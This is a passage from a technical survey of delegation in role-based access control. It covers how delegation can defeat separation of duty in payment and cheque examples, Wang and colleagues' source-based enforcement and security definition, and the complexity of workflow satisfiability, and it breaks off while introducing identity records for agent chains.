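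PBDM2 delegates from one role to another instead of between individuals. If the Treasurers are away, for example, some of their permissions can go to everyone in another role. An administrator has to carry out each delegation, so Alice could not delegate on her own under PBDM2.

Zhang, Oh and Sandhu left separation of duty to future work. Temporary roles make it harder to enforce, because the company's list of mutually exclusive roles includes Treasurer and Auditor but not the temporary role D1. If Bob is an Auditor and Alice assigns him to D1, he can approve payments, but a check that only compares role names will not detect the conflict. The company would have to state the constraint in terms of permissions, or derive the conflict from what D1 contains.

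### Grants and transfers

In all these models Alice keeps her role after she delegates it. Crampton and Khambhammettu observed that earlier RBAC research had studied such grants extensively but had largely ignored transfers, in which the delegator loses the role, because transfers are more complex to enforce.

Their model covers both. The choice matters when a policy limits how many people may have a right at the same time. If the company already has the maximum of two Treasurers, Alice can transfer her role but cannot grant it. *Scalable Role-based Access Control Using The EOS Blockchain* (2020) gives such limits as the reason some organisations need transfers, although the system it describes supports only grants.

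Crampton and Khambhammettu also proposed authorising delegations by administrative scope, which a system works out from the role hierarchy. They showed that this is more efficient than listing permitted delegations in relations such as can-delegate. In the journal version of their paper, published in 2008, they applied the same idea to the delegation of tasks in workflow systems.

### What the conflict check examines

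The table shows what happens in the four main grant models when Alice delegates to Bob. In each model, the system makes its checks when she delegates.

| Model | What Bob receives | Can he pass it to Dan? | What the system checks about Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBDM0 | The Treasurer role | No | He is an original member of a permitted role |
| RBDM1 | The Treasurer role and any roles below it | No | The same, but inherited membership also counts |
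| RDM2000 | The Treasurer role, or a role below it | Yes, if Alice and the depth limit allow it | He satisfies the prerequisite condition and has no conflicting role |
| PBDM0 | Any permissions that Alice may delegate | Yes, if the depth limit allows it | He satisfies the prerequisite condition |

Only RDM2000 includes a check for conflicting roles. Zhang and colleagues required a system to enforce constraints, including separation of duty, while it carries out delegations and revocations. In 2001 they suggested a rule of this form as a possible extension:

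error() ← in(u, users(PE1)) & in(u, users(QE1))

It produces an error whenever the same user is both a production engineer and a quality engineer, however he or she came to have the two roles. The version in their 2003 paper applies to a proposed delegation:

error(u, r, u′, r′) ← conflicting(r′, r″) & in(u′, r″)

Here u is the delegator, r is the delegator's role, u′ is the delegatee and r′ is the role the delegatee would receive. The rule produces an error if the delegatee already has a role r″ that conflicts with r′. If Bob is an Auditor, the system therefore refuses to give him the Treasurer role, even if a can_delegate rule permits the delegation. This prevents the conflict even though the company forgot to exclude auditors from its second rule.

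The check counts all the roles that Bob has at that moment, whether an administrator assigned them, a colleague delegated them or he inherits them. In the logic program that Zhang and colleagues printed with their paper, however, it doesn't count the roles he would inherit through the new one. Suppose a company has declared Treasurer and Auditor to be in conflict, and the Finance Director delegates that role to Bob, who is an Auditor. Bob would inherit the Treasurer role, but the check would pass unless the company had also declared Finance Director and Auditor to be in conflict.

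The 2003 rule applies to delegations, so it does not cover roles that administrators assign afterwards. If Bob receives the Treasurer role by delegation on Friday and an administrator makes him an Auditor on Saturday, the company needs another constraint to stop the second assignment. The published procedure also does not repeat the conflict check when Bob activates the delegated role. The system then checks only that nobody has revoked the delegation or an earlier one it depends on.

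Zhang and colleagues gave a second rule for pairs of users who must not share a role, such as a married couple:

error(u, r, u′, r′) ← conflicting(u′, u″) & in(u″, r′)

This rule compares Bob with the current members of the role, so it would stop the delegation if he were married to Alice or Carol. It treats Alice like any other Treasurer, even though she is the delegator. In both rules, the delegator and the delegator's role appear on the left of the arrow but not in the conditions on the right. Neither rule refers to a particular payment. Zhang and colleagues' check would therefore let Alice prepare a payment, delegate the Treasurer role to Bob and have him approve it. They left a full treatment of constraints to future work.

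## How delegation defeats separation of duty, 2001 to 2008

A delegation model checks whether Alice may pass on a role and whether Bob may receive it. Alice and Bob can meet both conditions and still defeat separation of duty. Researchers published worked examples of this between 2001 and 2008, and the examples rely on three mechanisms:

- Accumulation: one user gathers conflicting permissions by receiving them from others.
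- Alternation: a user gives up and takes back conflicting roles in turn, and so never holds both at once.
- Double use: two users perform the conflicting steps, but both of them use the authority of the same person.

### Accumulation in a cheque department

Schaad wrote RBAC96 and the delegation model RBDM0 as a program in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and then asks questions about them. He used the program to simulate a department that issues cheques. An accountant prepares each cheque, a supervisor signs it and a clerk dispatches it, and no single person should be able to do all three. The department has four members:

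| User | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas | Supervisor | Sign |
| Jonathan | Accountant and Clerk | Prepare, dispatch |
| Jeremy | Clerk | Dispatch |
| James | Clerk | Dispatch |

Supervisor and Accountant are mutually exclusive, and so are Accountant and Clerk. Jonathan therefore breaks static separation before any delegation, and the program reports this when queried. In the scenario, the department tolerates the violation because it is short of staff. Jonathan also breaks simple dynamic separation when he activates both roles together, and the department tolerates that too.

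Two cheques then pass through the department. One is for a supplier. Jonathan prepares it, Andreas signs it and James dispatches it, with no further conflict. The other is an urgent refund to an important customer, so Jonathan both prepares and dispatches it. This breaks object-based separation because he has acted on the same cheque in two exclusive roles.

Only operational separation still holds. Jonathan cannot sign cheques, so his permissions do not cover the whole task. In Schaad's model, users cannot change this through their ordinary work, because they cannot alter their own roles. But Andreas delegates the Supervisor role to Jonathan. The program adds one fact to its records, and at the next query about operational separation, it lists all three permissions under Jonathan's name.

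The delegation followed the program's rules, which require only that Andreas is an original member of Supervisor and that Jonathan is not. The rules don't consider Jonathan's other roles. Jonathan may not even have the legal authority to sign for the account, but the computer lets any member of Supervisor print a signature on a cheque.

Supervisor and Accountant are exclusive, so the delegation would have broken static separation even if Jonathan had never been a clerk. The three conflicts that the department had already tolerated were therefore not the cause. The rules could have detected the new conflict, but the program did not apply them when Andreas delegated his role. Schaad concluded that an organisation can no longer rely on checking for conflicts when it sets up the system, because users create new role memberships while the system is running. It has to check at every delegation,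 ideally before the delegation takes effect. The conflict rule that Zhang and colleagues published for RDM2000 in 2003 is a check of this kind.

The result also depends on which permissions the check counts. Schaad's operational check counts only the permissions of roles that belong to some exclusive pair. Suppose the department had declared Accountant and Clerk exclusive but had not put Supervisor in any exclusive pair. After the delegation, Jonathan would have the same three permissions, but the check would not count the permission to sign, so it would report no conflict.

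Users can accumulate individual tasks as well as roles. *A Workflow Instance-based Model-checking Approach to Analysing Organisational Controls* (Schaad and Sohr, 2006) models a bank's loan process in which employees can delegate a task to a colleague whose role covers that type of task. If the borrower is an industrial customer, one clerk must enter the customer's data and a different clerk must verify it. In the paper's example, the second clerk delegates the verification to the clerk who entered the data. Either the system prevents the first clerk from verifying the data and the loan application is stuck, or the clerk verifies their own work.

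A check that only compares roles would not detect this, because the conflict comes from what the clerk has already done for this customer. Schaad and Sohr therefore wrote the rule in terms of past tasks, as a formula for a model checker, a program that searches the possible sequences of steps for a violation. But their printed formula checks only the previous step, and their model counts a delegation as a step. Taken literally, the formula would miss the violation in their own example, where the delegation comes between entering the data and verifying it. To detect it, the formula would have to check all earlier steps.

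### Alternation between two permissions

A check at every delegation covers the permissions a user would hold at that moment. Schaad's doctoral thesis, *A Framework for Organisational Control Principles* (2003), described how a user can get around a rule about current permissions by never holding conflicting ones at the same time. He wrote his model in Alloy, a specification language with a tool that searches for sequences of states that meet given conditions. To explore how delegation and separation of duty affect each other, he required a separation rule to hold throughout a short sequence in which users could access an object, delegate a permission or revoke one at each step.

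The rule in his example concerns two permissions, auth1 and auth2, that together are enough to complete a sensitive task. A user may hold both, but whenever a user tries to access an object, the system refuses if the user holds both at that moment. User p1 has both permissions and so cannot use either. With the help of a colleague, p2, the user can get around the rule in five steps:

| Step | What p1 does | What p1 holds afterwards | Result of the separation check |
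|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delegates auth2 to p2 and loses it | auth1 | No check |
| 2 | Uses auth1 on the object | auth1 | Passes |
| 3 | Revokes auth2 from p2 | auth1 and auth2 | No check |
| 4 | Delegates auth1 to p2 and loses it | auth2 | No check |
| 5 | Uses auth2 on the same object | auth2 | Passes |

If auth1 is the permission to prepare a payment and auth2 the permission to approve it, p1 has now prepared and approved the same payment. (The code printed in the thesis delegates auth2 again in step 4, but the text beside it has auth1, which is the version that works.)

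The colleague, p2, does not have to do anything, which is why Wang and colleagues, who retell the example, describe it as an attack by a single user. In a system where the delegatee must accept a delegation before it takes effect, p2 would have to agree to each one but might not know what they were for.

Alternation requires a transfer, because p1 would still hold both permissions after a grant. In Schaad's model, a user can lose a delegated permission only if the user holds it directly. If the permission comes from a role, the delegator keeps it, because removing it from the role would take it away from all the other members. The example therefore works in Schaad's model only with permissions that p1 holds directly. Users can alternate between two roles in the same way in models that let them transfer whole roles, such as those of Crampton and Khambhammettu and of Wang and colleagues.

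Checking for conflicts at every delegation does not stop p1. Each delegation leaves p1 with fewer permissions, and p2 receives one permission at a time and never has both. A stricter rule that forbids any user to hold both permissions at any time would work, because p1 would break it at the start. Schaad reported that this example led him to change his own rule.

A record of past actions would also stop p1. In step 5 the system checks only p1's current permissions, which no longer include auth1. If it had recorded that p1 used auth1 on the same object in step 2, it could refuse. The history-based rule in the same thesis does this by forbidding a user to use all the critical permissions on one object. Wang and colleagues pointed out that most existing workflow systems already record who performed each step, because they need this information to enforce their constraints. Alternation is therefore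 a threat mainly to systems that check only the permissions a user holds at the time.

Simple dynamic separation has a similar weakness even without delegation, because users can switch from one exclusive role to the other. Schaad and Sohr closed this loophole in their loan process with a rule that anyone who has activated the role for the early steps may not later activate the role for the final ones.

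### Double use of one Treasurer's role

Wang and colleagues showed that a record of who performed each step is not enough to enforce separation of duty either. In the payment example, each payment needs two different Treasurers, but a Treasurer may transfer the role to a Clerk. Alice, a Treasurer, and Bob, a Clerk, decide to pay themselves without involving Carol, the other Treasurer.

| Step | Who has Alice's role afterwards | What the system checks | Result |
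|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice transfers the Treasurer role to Bob | Bob | Alice is a Treasurer and Bob is a Clerk | Passes |
| 2. Bob prepares a payment to Alice | Bob | Bob has the Treasurer role | Passes |
| 3. Alice revokes the role from Bob | Alice | Alice made the transfer | Passes |
| 4. Alice approves the payment | Alice | Alice has the Treasurer role, and someone else prepared the payment | Passes |

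The system accurately records that Bob prepared the payment, Alice approved it, and both had the Treasurer role at the time. But the authority for both steps came from Alice, who had chosen Bob to be a Treasurer just long enough to prepare the payment. Only one Treasurer therefore agreed to the payment, although the company wanted two to agree to every payment.

The conflict check that Schaad called for would not stop this attack, because the company allows Bob to hold both the Clerk and Treasurer roles, and Alice never gains a role she did not have at the start. Allowing only transfers does not stop it either. The number of Treasurers stays the same, as the company intended, but two people use the same membership at different times, which Wang and colleagues compared to copying a privilege. If the company allowed grants, the attack would be even easier, since Alice could give Bob the role,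 let him prepare the payment, and then approve it herself without revoking anything.

The attack works without a long delegation chain. Wang and colleagues assume that a delegatee cannot delegate a role further and that only the delegator can revoke it, so their model is about as restrictive as RBDM0 on these points.

Wang and colleagues blamed the way designers add delegation to existing systems. The simplest method is to put a delegation module on top of the access control system. When Alice delegates her role to Bob, the module changes the stored permissions so that Bob has the role, and the rest of the system carries on as before, without taking into account that the role is really Alice's. Of the five workflow models they cited, only one covered delegation.

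Delegation can also defeat the opposite kind of rule, which requires the same person to perform both steps. Wang and colleagues describe an institution with a sensitive task that only a member of both r1 and r2 may complete. For instance, r1 could be a role for accountants and r2 a role for lawyers, if the institution wants someone with both qualifications to decide a case. The first step, s1, requires r1 and the second, s2, requires r2. The constraint is

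ct⟨s1, s2, =⟩

which means that the same user must perform both. Alice belongs only to r1 and Bob only to r2, so neither can complete the task, and they cannot share it. But if Alice delegates r1 to Bob, by a grant or a transfer, he can perform both steps himself.

This is accumulation again, but a check for mutually exclusive roles cannot detect it, because r1 and r2 are not exclusive. The institution wants one person to have both. It used membership of a role as evidence of a qualification, but Alice can give Bob the membership without making him an accountant.

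### A definition of security

Each of these examples breaks a particular rule in a particular system. Wang and colleagues wanted a general way to tell whether delegation makes a system less secure. According to their definition, a system is secure with respect to delegation if no group of users can complete, by delegating among themselves, a task that they could not complete without delegation. They write this as

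∀t ∈ T, ∀U′ ⊆ U: can_complete(t, U′, U′, γ) ⇒ can_complete(t, U′, ∅, γ)

Here T is the set of tasks, U is the set of all users, U′ is any group of users, and γ is the state of the system before any delegation. The second item in the brackets is the group that performs the task, and the third is the group whose members may delegate. The formula therefore means that any group that can complete a task when its members may delegate can also complete it when nobody may delegate.

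The definition follows from the purpose of delegation, which is to let one user act on another's behalf. If Alice delegates a role to Bob, he should not be able to do anything that the two of them could not already do together. Alice gains no power by delegating, so together they should be no more powerful than before. The same reasoning applies to larger groups.

The table applies the definition to the payment, where Alice and Carol are Treasurers and Bob and Dan are Clerks:

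| Group | Can they complete a payment without delegation? | Can they complete it by delegating among themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carol | Yes | Yes |
| Bob and Dan | No | No |
| Alice and Bob | No | Yes |

The last row is enough to make the system insecure.

The definition still allows useful delegation. If Alice falls ill and transfers her role to Bob, he and Carol can complete payments together, although Bob could not have taken part before the transfer. The definition permits this because the extra authority came from Alice, who is outside their group. It does not let a group gain authority through delegation among its own members.

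To apply the definition to workflows, Wang and colleagues turn it into a game for one player, the adversary, who controls a group of users:

1. The adversary chooses a workflow and a group that cannot complete it without delegation. If there is no such combination, the adversary loses.
2. Before each step of the workflow, the adversary may make any delegations and revocations within the group that the company's rules allow.
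3. The adversary chooses a step that is ready to be performed and a member of the group to perform it. If that person does not have the necessary role at that moment, the adversary loses.
4. When all the steps are complete, the adversary wins if the people who performed them satisfy every constraint.

The system is secure only if the adversary cannot win. In the payment example, the adversary chooses the payment workflow, with Alice and Bob as the group. Before the first step, Alice transfers her role to Bob, who prepares the payment. She takes the role back before the next step, then approves the payment, so the adversary wins.

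The attack depends on the adversary being able to delegate between steps. If all delegations had to take place before the workflow began, either Alice or Bob would have the Treasurer role for the whole payment, but not both, because the company permits only transfers. They could not then provide two different people to perform the steps. A security test that considered only delegations made in advance would therefore miss the attack.

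The game does not depend on why people delegate. Alice and Bob might go through the same four steps in good faith, perhaps because Alice is busy only in the morning, and the payment would still have only one Treasurer's approval.

*Static Detection of Collusion Attacks in ARBAC-based Workflow Systems*, by Calzavara, Rabitti and colleagues, later adapted the definition to roles that administrators assign. In this version, a group that cannot complete a workflow with its original roles must not be able to complete it by assigning or removing roles. In one example, the same user must perform two steps, and the second step can be either of two tasks. User u1 is allowed to perform the first step and u2 is allowed to perform one of the two tasks, so neither can perform both steps. But u2 can assign a role that permits the other task. If u2 assigns it to u1, u1 can complete the workflow. Since u2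 does not hold that role, the same kind of collusion can occur without delegation.

Calzavara and colleagues also built a tool to look for such attacks and tested it on 21 workflows set in a hospital. Nine were open to collusion, of which the tool identified six and could not decide about three, all of which required the same person to perform certain steps. It classified all 12 secure workflows correctly. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the results do not measure how common the problem is in real hospitals.

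### Why not worry about two real Treasurers?

Alice and Carol could steal from the company without delegating anything if one prepared a false payment and the other approved it. It may therefore seem inconsistent to call the system insecure just because Alice can do the same with Bob.

The definition requires only that a group can do no more with delegation than without it, so it still permits collusion that was already possible. The company accepted the risk that two Treasurers might conspire when it decided that two Treasurers were enough for a payment, but it did not agree that one Treasurer and any Clerk were enough.

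Suppose the company has two Treasurers and 20 Clerks. Without delegation, only the two Treasurers can complete a false payment together. Delegation also lets either Treasurer do it with any Clerk, which raises the number of possible pairs from one to 41. Alice can then choose the Clerk most likely to agree.

The company allows Clerks to act as Treasurers so that a Clerk can replace a Treasurer who is away, and the other Treasurer still has to agree to the payment. When Alice and Bob use her role twice, she isn't away, and no other Treasurer is involved, so the permission doesn't show that the company trusts its Clerks in this case.

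The definition is weaker in another respect, because it can permit accumulation. Suppose the cheque department's system checks only whether each person has the necessary role, and not whether the same person performs more than one step. Before the delegation, Andreas and Jonathan could already complete a cheque together if Jonathan prepared it, Andreas signed it and Jonathan dispatched it. After the delegation, Jonathan can do all three steps himself. But the two of them gain nothing as a group, and if Jonathan is treated as a group of one, his new power comes from outside that group. The delegation therefore satisfies Wang and colleagues' definition, although it breaks Schaad's operational rule.

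Wang and colleagues accept this kind of result because they regard delegators as taking part in the task by having someone else act for them. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent fraud, since Jonathan could not have signed the cheque unless Andreas had trusted him with the role. It is less convincing if the aim is also to catch mistakes. If Andreas is ill at home and Jonathan enters the wrong amount, nobody else will look at the cheque before it goes out.

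## Enforcing separation of duty under delegation, from 2008

The company in the payment example wants to stop Alice and Bob from using one Treasurer's authority twice, but still wants a Clerk to be able to fill in for a Treasurer who is ill. Wang and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Static enforcement forbids risky delegations in advance, dynamic enforcement examines each payment once it is complete, and source-based enforcement checks whose authority a person is using at each step.

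### Forbidding delegations in advance

In static enforcement, the company writes its delegation rules so that no group can gain power by following them. In the payment system, the rules can_transfer(Treasurer, Treasurer) and can_receive(Clerk, Treasurer) together let any Treasurer transfer that role to any Clerk.

If the company removes either rule, Alice and Bob cannot carry out their plan, but then nobody can replace Carol when she is ill. A milder rule would not help, because any Treasurer who can transfer the role to a Clerk can also take it back halfway through a payment.

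Static enforcement lets an administrator check the rules before anyone uses the system, and it requires no changes to the existing software. But the rules cannot account for what a delegatee will do with a role. Suppose Treasurers also reconcile the company's bank statements, which one person may do alone. Even if Bob needed the role only for that, the company would have to refuse him.

Some delegations can still be allowed. Wang's *Access Control Policy Management* (2009) gives the example of a three-step task. Two different members of role r1 must perform the first two steps, and a member of r2 performs the third. The organisation has two members of r1 and one of r2. If a member of r1 could delegate to the member of r2, those two could complete the task without the other member of r1, so the rules must forbid that delegation. The member of r2 can safely delegate to a member of r1, because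 both members of r1 still have to take part.

Schaad had already listed several ways to resolve conflicts between delegation and separation of duty in 2001. One was to name roles that nobody may delegate, or users who may not delegate them, which is a form of static enforcement. Schaad also suggested that a system could:

- consider which roles the delegatee already has or is using;
- consider what the delegatee has already done;
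- revoke a delegated role as soon as possible;
- suspend the delegatee's own roles while he or she covers for a colleague.

Revoking the delegation promptly would not have stopped Alice, who took her role back from Bob as soon as he had prepared the payment. Suspending the delegatee's own roles would have prevented Jonathan, in the cheque department, from holding all three permissions at once. But he could still have prepared a cheque as an accountant, signed it while covering for Andreas, and dispatched it after his own roles were restored. To prevent this, the system would also have to consider his history.

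Schaad's last suggestion was to divide each role into a function, such as supervisor, and an official position, such as Group Manager. A user could delegate a function only to someone in the same position. Andreas is a Group Manager and Jonathan is a Team Manager, so Andreas could not let Jonathan sign cheques. But Andreas is the department's only Group Manager, so nobody could sign cheques while he was away.

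Nassr (2023), in *Managing Delegation and Conflicts of Interest in Role-Based Access Control*, argues that most organisations have not accepted existing delegation models because these ignore lines of authority. In Nassr's model, the line managers of both the delegator and the delegatee approve a delegation. Unlike a static rule, a manager can ask why Bob needs the Treasurer role. But if Alice falls ill on a Friday evening, reaching two managers may be as hard as reaching an administrator.

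### Checking the group afterwards

Dynamic enforcement allows the delegation, then checks how people used it. The system keeps a record of γ, the state before any delegation, and a list of participants for each payment. When someone performs a step with their own role, the system adds them to the list. If they use a delegated role, it adds the delegator as well. After the last step, the system checks whether the people on the list could have completed the payment in state γ without delegation. If not, it voids the result and reverses the steps where necessary.

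When Bob prepares a payment with Alice's role, the system lists both of them. If Alice then takes the role back and approves the payment, the list still contains only her and Bob. She is the only Treasurer on it, so the two could not have completed the payment without delegation, and the system rejects it. If Alice is really ill and Carol approves the payment, the list contains Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice and Carol could have completed the payment without delegation, so the system confirms it.

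This procedure follows from Wang and colleagues' definition of security, and it can be too lenient for the same reason. Suppose the payment has a third step, filing the receipt, which any Treasurer or Clerk may perform. Alice and Bob use Alice's role for the first two steps, and Carol files the receipt. The list now contains two Treasurers, Alice and Carol, who could have prepared and approved the payment properly, so the system confirms the payment even though Carol neither prepared nor approved it.

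The check also comes late, so the company would have to hold the money until the system had confirmed the payment. Otherwise, it might not be able to recover the money.

### The workflow satisfaction problem

The question that the system asks at the end is an instance of the workflow satisfaction problem (WSP), which later researchers usually call the workflow satisfiability problem. Given a set of users U, a workflow w = ⟨S, ≺, C⟩ and a state γ, the problem is whether one can assign a user in U to every step in S so that:

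- each user is authorised in γ to perform the assigned step;
- the assignments together satisfy every constraint in C.

Wang and colleagues write this as wsp(U, w, γ). For the payment, wsp({Alice, Bob}, w, γ) is false and wsp({Alice, Carol}, w, γ) is true.

The answer is obvious for two steps, but with many steps the problem resembles colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. The steps are the countries, the users are the colours, and two steps are neighbours if different people must perform them. Wang and Li proved in 2007 that this workflow satisfaction problem is NP-complete, so the time needed to solve it may grow exponentially with the size of the workflow.

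Wang and colleagues nevertheless thought that dynamic enforcement might be fast enough in practice, because real workflows usually have few steps. Each step also adds at most two participants, so a payment with two steps involves at most four people and 4² = 16 possible assignments. Five steps involve at most 10 people and 100,000 assignments, which a computer can still try one by one. With ten steps, there may be 20 people and about 10 trillion assignments, so the system would need a better method.

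Better methods exist for many workflows. dos Santos and Ranise (2017), in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, explain that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the constraints only require the same user or different users. This means that a computer can solve it in time

f(k) · nᵃ

where k is the number of steps, n is the size of the whole problem and a is a constant. The function f may grow very quickly, but if the number of steps stays small, the company can employ many more people without making the problem much harder. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, improved the known bounds. They also extended the result to other constraints, such as limits on how many steps one person may perform. In experiments that dos Santos and Ranise describe, specialised algorithms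 handled workflows of up to 30 steps better than a general-purpose solver, which ran out of memory.

These results depend on the constraints. Wang found that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in general, so a company that defines its own relations between users, such as conflicts of interest, may lose this advantage. Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar (2019) point out in *Bounded and Approximate Strong Satisfiability in Workflows* that the problem also becomes harder if the steps vary from one case to another. The steps would vary if, for example, the company required an extra approval for large payments.

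### Checking the source at each step

Source-based enforcement avoids the workflow satisfaction problem. Each time a user u asks to perform a step, u presents a pair ⟨uₒ, r⟩, where r is the role and uₒ is its source. The pair is valid only if u is a member of r and uₒ = u, or if uₒ has delegated r to u and not revoked it. The system then checks the constraints as if uₒ were performing the step.

Suppose Bob prepares the payment to Alice with the role she transferred to him. He presents ⟨Alice, Treasurer⟩ because he has no other source for the role. Alice takes the role back and presents the same pair when she tries to approve the payment. The system compares the two sources, finds Alice both times, and refuses the approval. If Carol approves the payment instead, the sources are Alice and Carol, and the payment goes through.

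The company has to change the part of its workflow system that evaluates constraints, and the system has to record both the performer and the source of every step. But each check takes only a few identity comparisons, so Wang and colleagues expected almost no loss of speed. The system refuses a bad payment before anyone completes it.

Wang and colleagues provide two types of constraint. Suppose u performs step s with source uₒ, and u′ has performed an earlier step s′ with source u′ₒ. The constraint is

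ct⟨s, s′, ρ, i⟩

where ρ is a relation between users, such as ≠ or =, and i is the type. A Type-1 constraint compares only the sources:

(uₒ, u′ₒ) ∈ ρ

A Type-2 constraint compares every pairing of performers and sources:

(u, u′) ∈ ρ ∧ (uₒ, u′) ∈ ρ ∧ (u, u′ₒ) ∈ ρ ∧ (uₒ, u′ₒ) ∈ ρ

For the payment, ρ is ≠, so Type-1 requires two different sources. Type-2 also requires two different performers, and neither performer may be the source of the other step.

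Comparing performers with sources matters when people can choose their own reviewers. Suppose preparing and approving payments require separate roles, and Alice is a Preparer and Bob is an Approver. Alice delegates her role to Bob, who prepares a payment, and Bob delegates his own role to Dan, who approves it. Bob has then chosen the person who checks his work. A system that compared only performers with performers and sources with sources would allow this, because the performers are Bob and Dan and the sources are Alice and Bob. A Type-2 constraint prevents it, because Bob is both the performer of the first step and the source for the second.

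### Why the sources are enough for the theorem

Wang and colleagues proved that a workflow system with source-based enforcement is secure with respect to delegation. Type-1 constraints are sufficient, and Type-2 constraints only add requirements.

The proof, which Wang gives in full, takes a completed task and replaces the performer of each step with the source. The new assignment is valid without delegation for two reasons:

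1. Each source was authorised to perform the step in the original state γ. Users can delegate only roles of which they are members, and a delegation never creates a new original member.
2. The new assignment satisfies every constraint, because the system compared the sources when people performed the steps.

The sources could therefore have completed the task themselves in γ. In Wang and colleagues' game, all delegations are within the adversary's group, so every source belongs to it. If the adversary won, the group could have completed the task without delegation, which the rules exclude.

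A group can therefore complete a payment by delegating among its members only if it included two Treasurers before delegating, but this does not guarantee that either Treasurer looked at the payment.

### Losing the second reader

Suppose Alice and Carol each transfer their Treasurer role to Bob. Wang and colleagues allow a user to receive the same role from several people, so Bob can choose which source to name for each step. He prepares a payment as ⟨Alice, Treasurer⟩ and approves it as ⟨Carol, Treasurer⟩. This satisfies a Type-1 constraint because the sources are different, even though Bob has approved his own work.

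The table compares both types with the company's original rule, which required only that different people perform the two steps.

| What happens | Original rule | Type-1 | Type-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob prepares with Alice's role, and Alice approves with it | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bob prepares with Alice's role, and Carol approves with her own | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Bob prepares with Alice's role and approves with Carol's | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
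| Bob prepares with Alice's role, and Dan approves with Carol's | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

If the company replaces its original rule with a Type-1 constraint, it stops Alice and Bob's fraud but loses a protection it already had. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, Bob performs one step with Alice's role and the other with his own. This satisfies their definition of security, as accumulation did in the cheque department.

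As in the cheque department, nobody else checks for mistakes. Alice and Carol may not know that they have both chosen Bob, and each may expect the other to read the payment. A company that separates duties to catch errors should therefore use a Type-2 constraint for the payment. Even then, two Clerks can complete a payment without a Treasurer reading it, as the last row of the table shows. To ensure that a Treasurer reads every payment, the company has to make one of the two permissions non-delegable.

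Wang and colleagues included Type-1 constraints partly for their flexibility. When the same person has to perform two steps, ρ is =. If Alice performs the first step and then leaves, a Type-1 constraint lets her delegate the second to Bob, because she remains the source of both. A Type-2 constraint would make the task wait until she returned. Wang adds that if the system has to keep working while people are away, every constraint that requires the same user must be Type-1. The source check also prevents the earlier attack in which Bob borrowed an accountant's role from Alice and combined it with his own lawyer role, because the two steps would have different sources.

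### Delegations that leave a payment unfinished

Strict constraints can also block honest work. Suppose Alice is ill and has transferred her role to Bob, who prepares a payment. Carol then goes on holiday and transfers her role to Bob as well. Bob is now the only person who can act as a Treasurer, but neither the original rule nor a Type-2 constraint lets him approve the payment he prepared, so it has to wait until Alice or Carol takes her role back. If Carol had chosen Dan, he could have approved it immediately.

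According to dos Santos and Ranise, *Delegation and satisfiability in workflow systems* (Crampton and Khambhammettu, 2008) proposed algorithms that grant a delegation request only if the workflow can still be completed afterwards. Such a system would refuse Carol's transfer to Bob, and she could then choose Dan. The test of Wang and colleagues protects against a different failure, so a delegation can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, if Alice transfers her role to Bob to commit fraud, they can still complete the payment, so the transfer passes Crampton and Khambhammettu's test.

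To test each request, the system must check whether suitable people remain for the unfinished steps, which is again a workflow satisfaction problem. Dos Santos and Ranise note that solving it afresh at every request is very inefficient. They describe later systems that compute the possible solutions before the workflow starts and consult them while it runs.

Other researchers have used delegation to unblock workflows that are already stuck. Crampton and Morisset proposed a mechanism that delegates automatically when no authorised user is available. *Enhancing Workflow Systems Resiliency by Using Delegation and Priority Concepts* (El Bakkali, 2013) combined delegation with priorities for the same purpose. Khan and Fong also considered changes by administrators, and asked whether any permitted change to people's authorisations would make it possible to complete a workflow.

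Wang's own solution let users prepare delegation plans in case they were unexpectedly absent. A user can list several delegatees for a role and choose whether the system delegates it to all of them, to the first who is available, or to one it selects. If Carol lists Bob first and Dan second, the system gives her role to Bob whenever he is available, even if he prepared the payment that is waiting for approval and so cannot approve it. If she lets the system select the delegatee, it can take the unfinished payment into account and choose Dan. Wang mentions a less flexible IBM product, which passed an overdue task to the user's supervisor and did not let anyone change this arrangement.

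### Only one step of delegation

The theorem depends on Wang and colleagues' restriction that a delegatee cannot delegate a role further, because the proof assumes that every source was an original member of the role.

Suppose the company removes the restriction but leaves the check unchanged. Alice transfers her Treasurer role to Bob, who transfers it to Dan. Dan prepares a payment and names Bob as the source of his role. Alice then recovers the role and approves the payment. The system compares Bob with Alice, finds two different people and accepts the payment, although the authority for both steps came from Alice. Wang suggested recording the whole delegation chain so that Alice would count as the source of both steps, but the published proof covers only roles that a delegatee receives directly from an original member.

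## Identity records in chains of programs, 1990 to 2026

Source-based enforcement compares the sources of two steps, so the payment system must identify whose authority each request relies on. This is simple when Bob uses Alice's role himself, because the system has a record of the delegation. But suppose Alice asks an agent to prepare a payment, and the agent passes the work to a sub-agent. The system receives the request from the sub-agent and can identify Alice and the first agent only if it also has a trustworthy record of them.

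### Signed delegations between machines

Engineers at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation faced the same problem with networks of machines. Gasser and McDermott (1990), in *An architecture for practical delegation in a distributed system*, described a technique that gave a server cryptographic proof that a user had authorised the delegation, and proof of the identity of each system that had received the user's authority. With both, the server could decide whether to allow a request and could log every system involved in it. The technique did not need a trusted server to be online, and it let users end a delegation by logging out.

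Their work was part of a larger design that Gasser, Goldstein and colleagues had presented in 1989 in *The Digital Distributed System Security Architecture*. In one example, a user at a workstation sends a query to a database system, which fetches a record from a file server. The file server has no direct connection to the user, who normally has to trust every system in between to pass on the query and the result accurately. In this design, a system needed a certificate to act for someone else. The certificate was a statement digitally signed by the delegating party.

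### Speaking for, quoting and acting for

People at the same company then worked out a logic for such requests. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) described the logic and a working system, and *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) gave a fuller mathematical account. In both papers, a principal is anything that can be the source of a request, including a person, a machine or an encryption key. "A says s" means that a server may proceed as though principal A had made the statement s. Lampson and colleagues pointed out that A may be absent and may never have seen s.

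Suppose Alice's agent asks a payment server to approve payment 17. The agent can relate to Alice in three ways:

- **It speaks for her**, written Agent ⇒ Alice. Anything the agent says counts as if Alice had said it, just like a message signed with her own key. The server treats the approval as Alice's and does not need to consider the agent at all.
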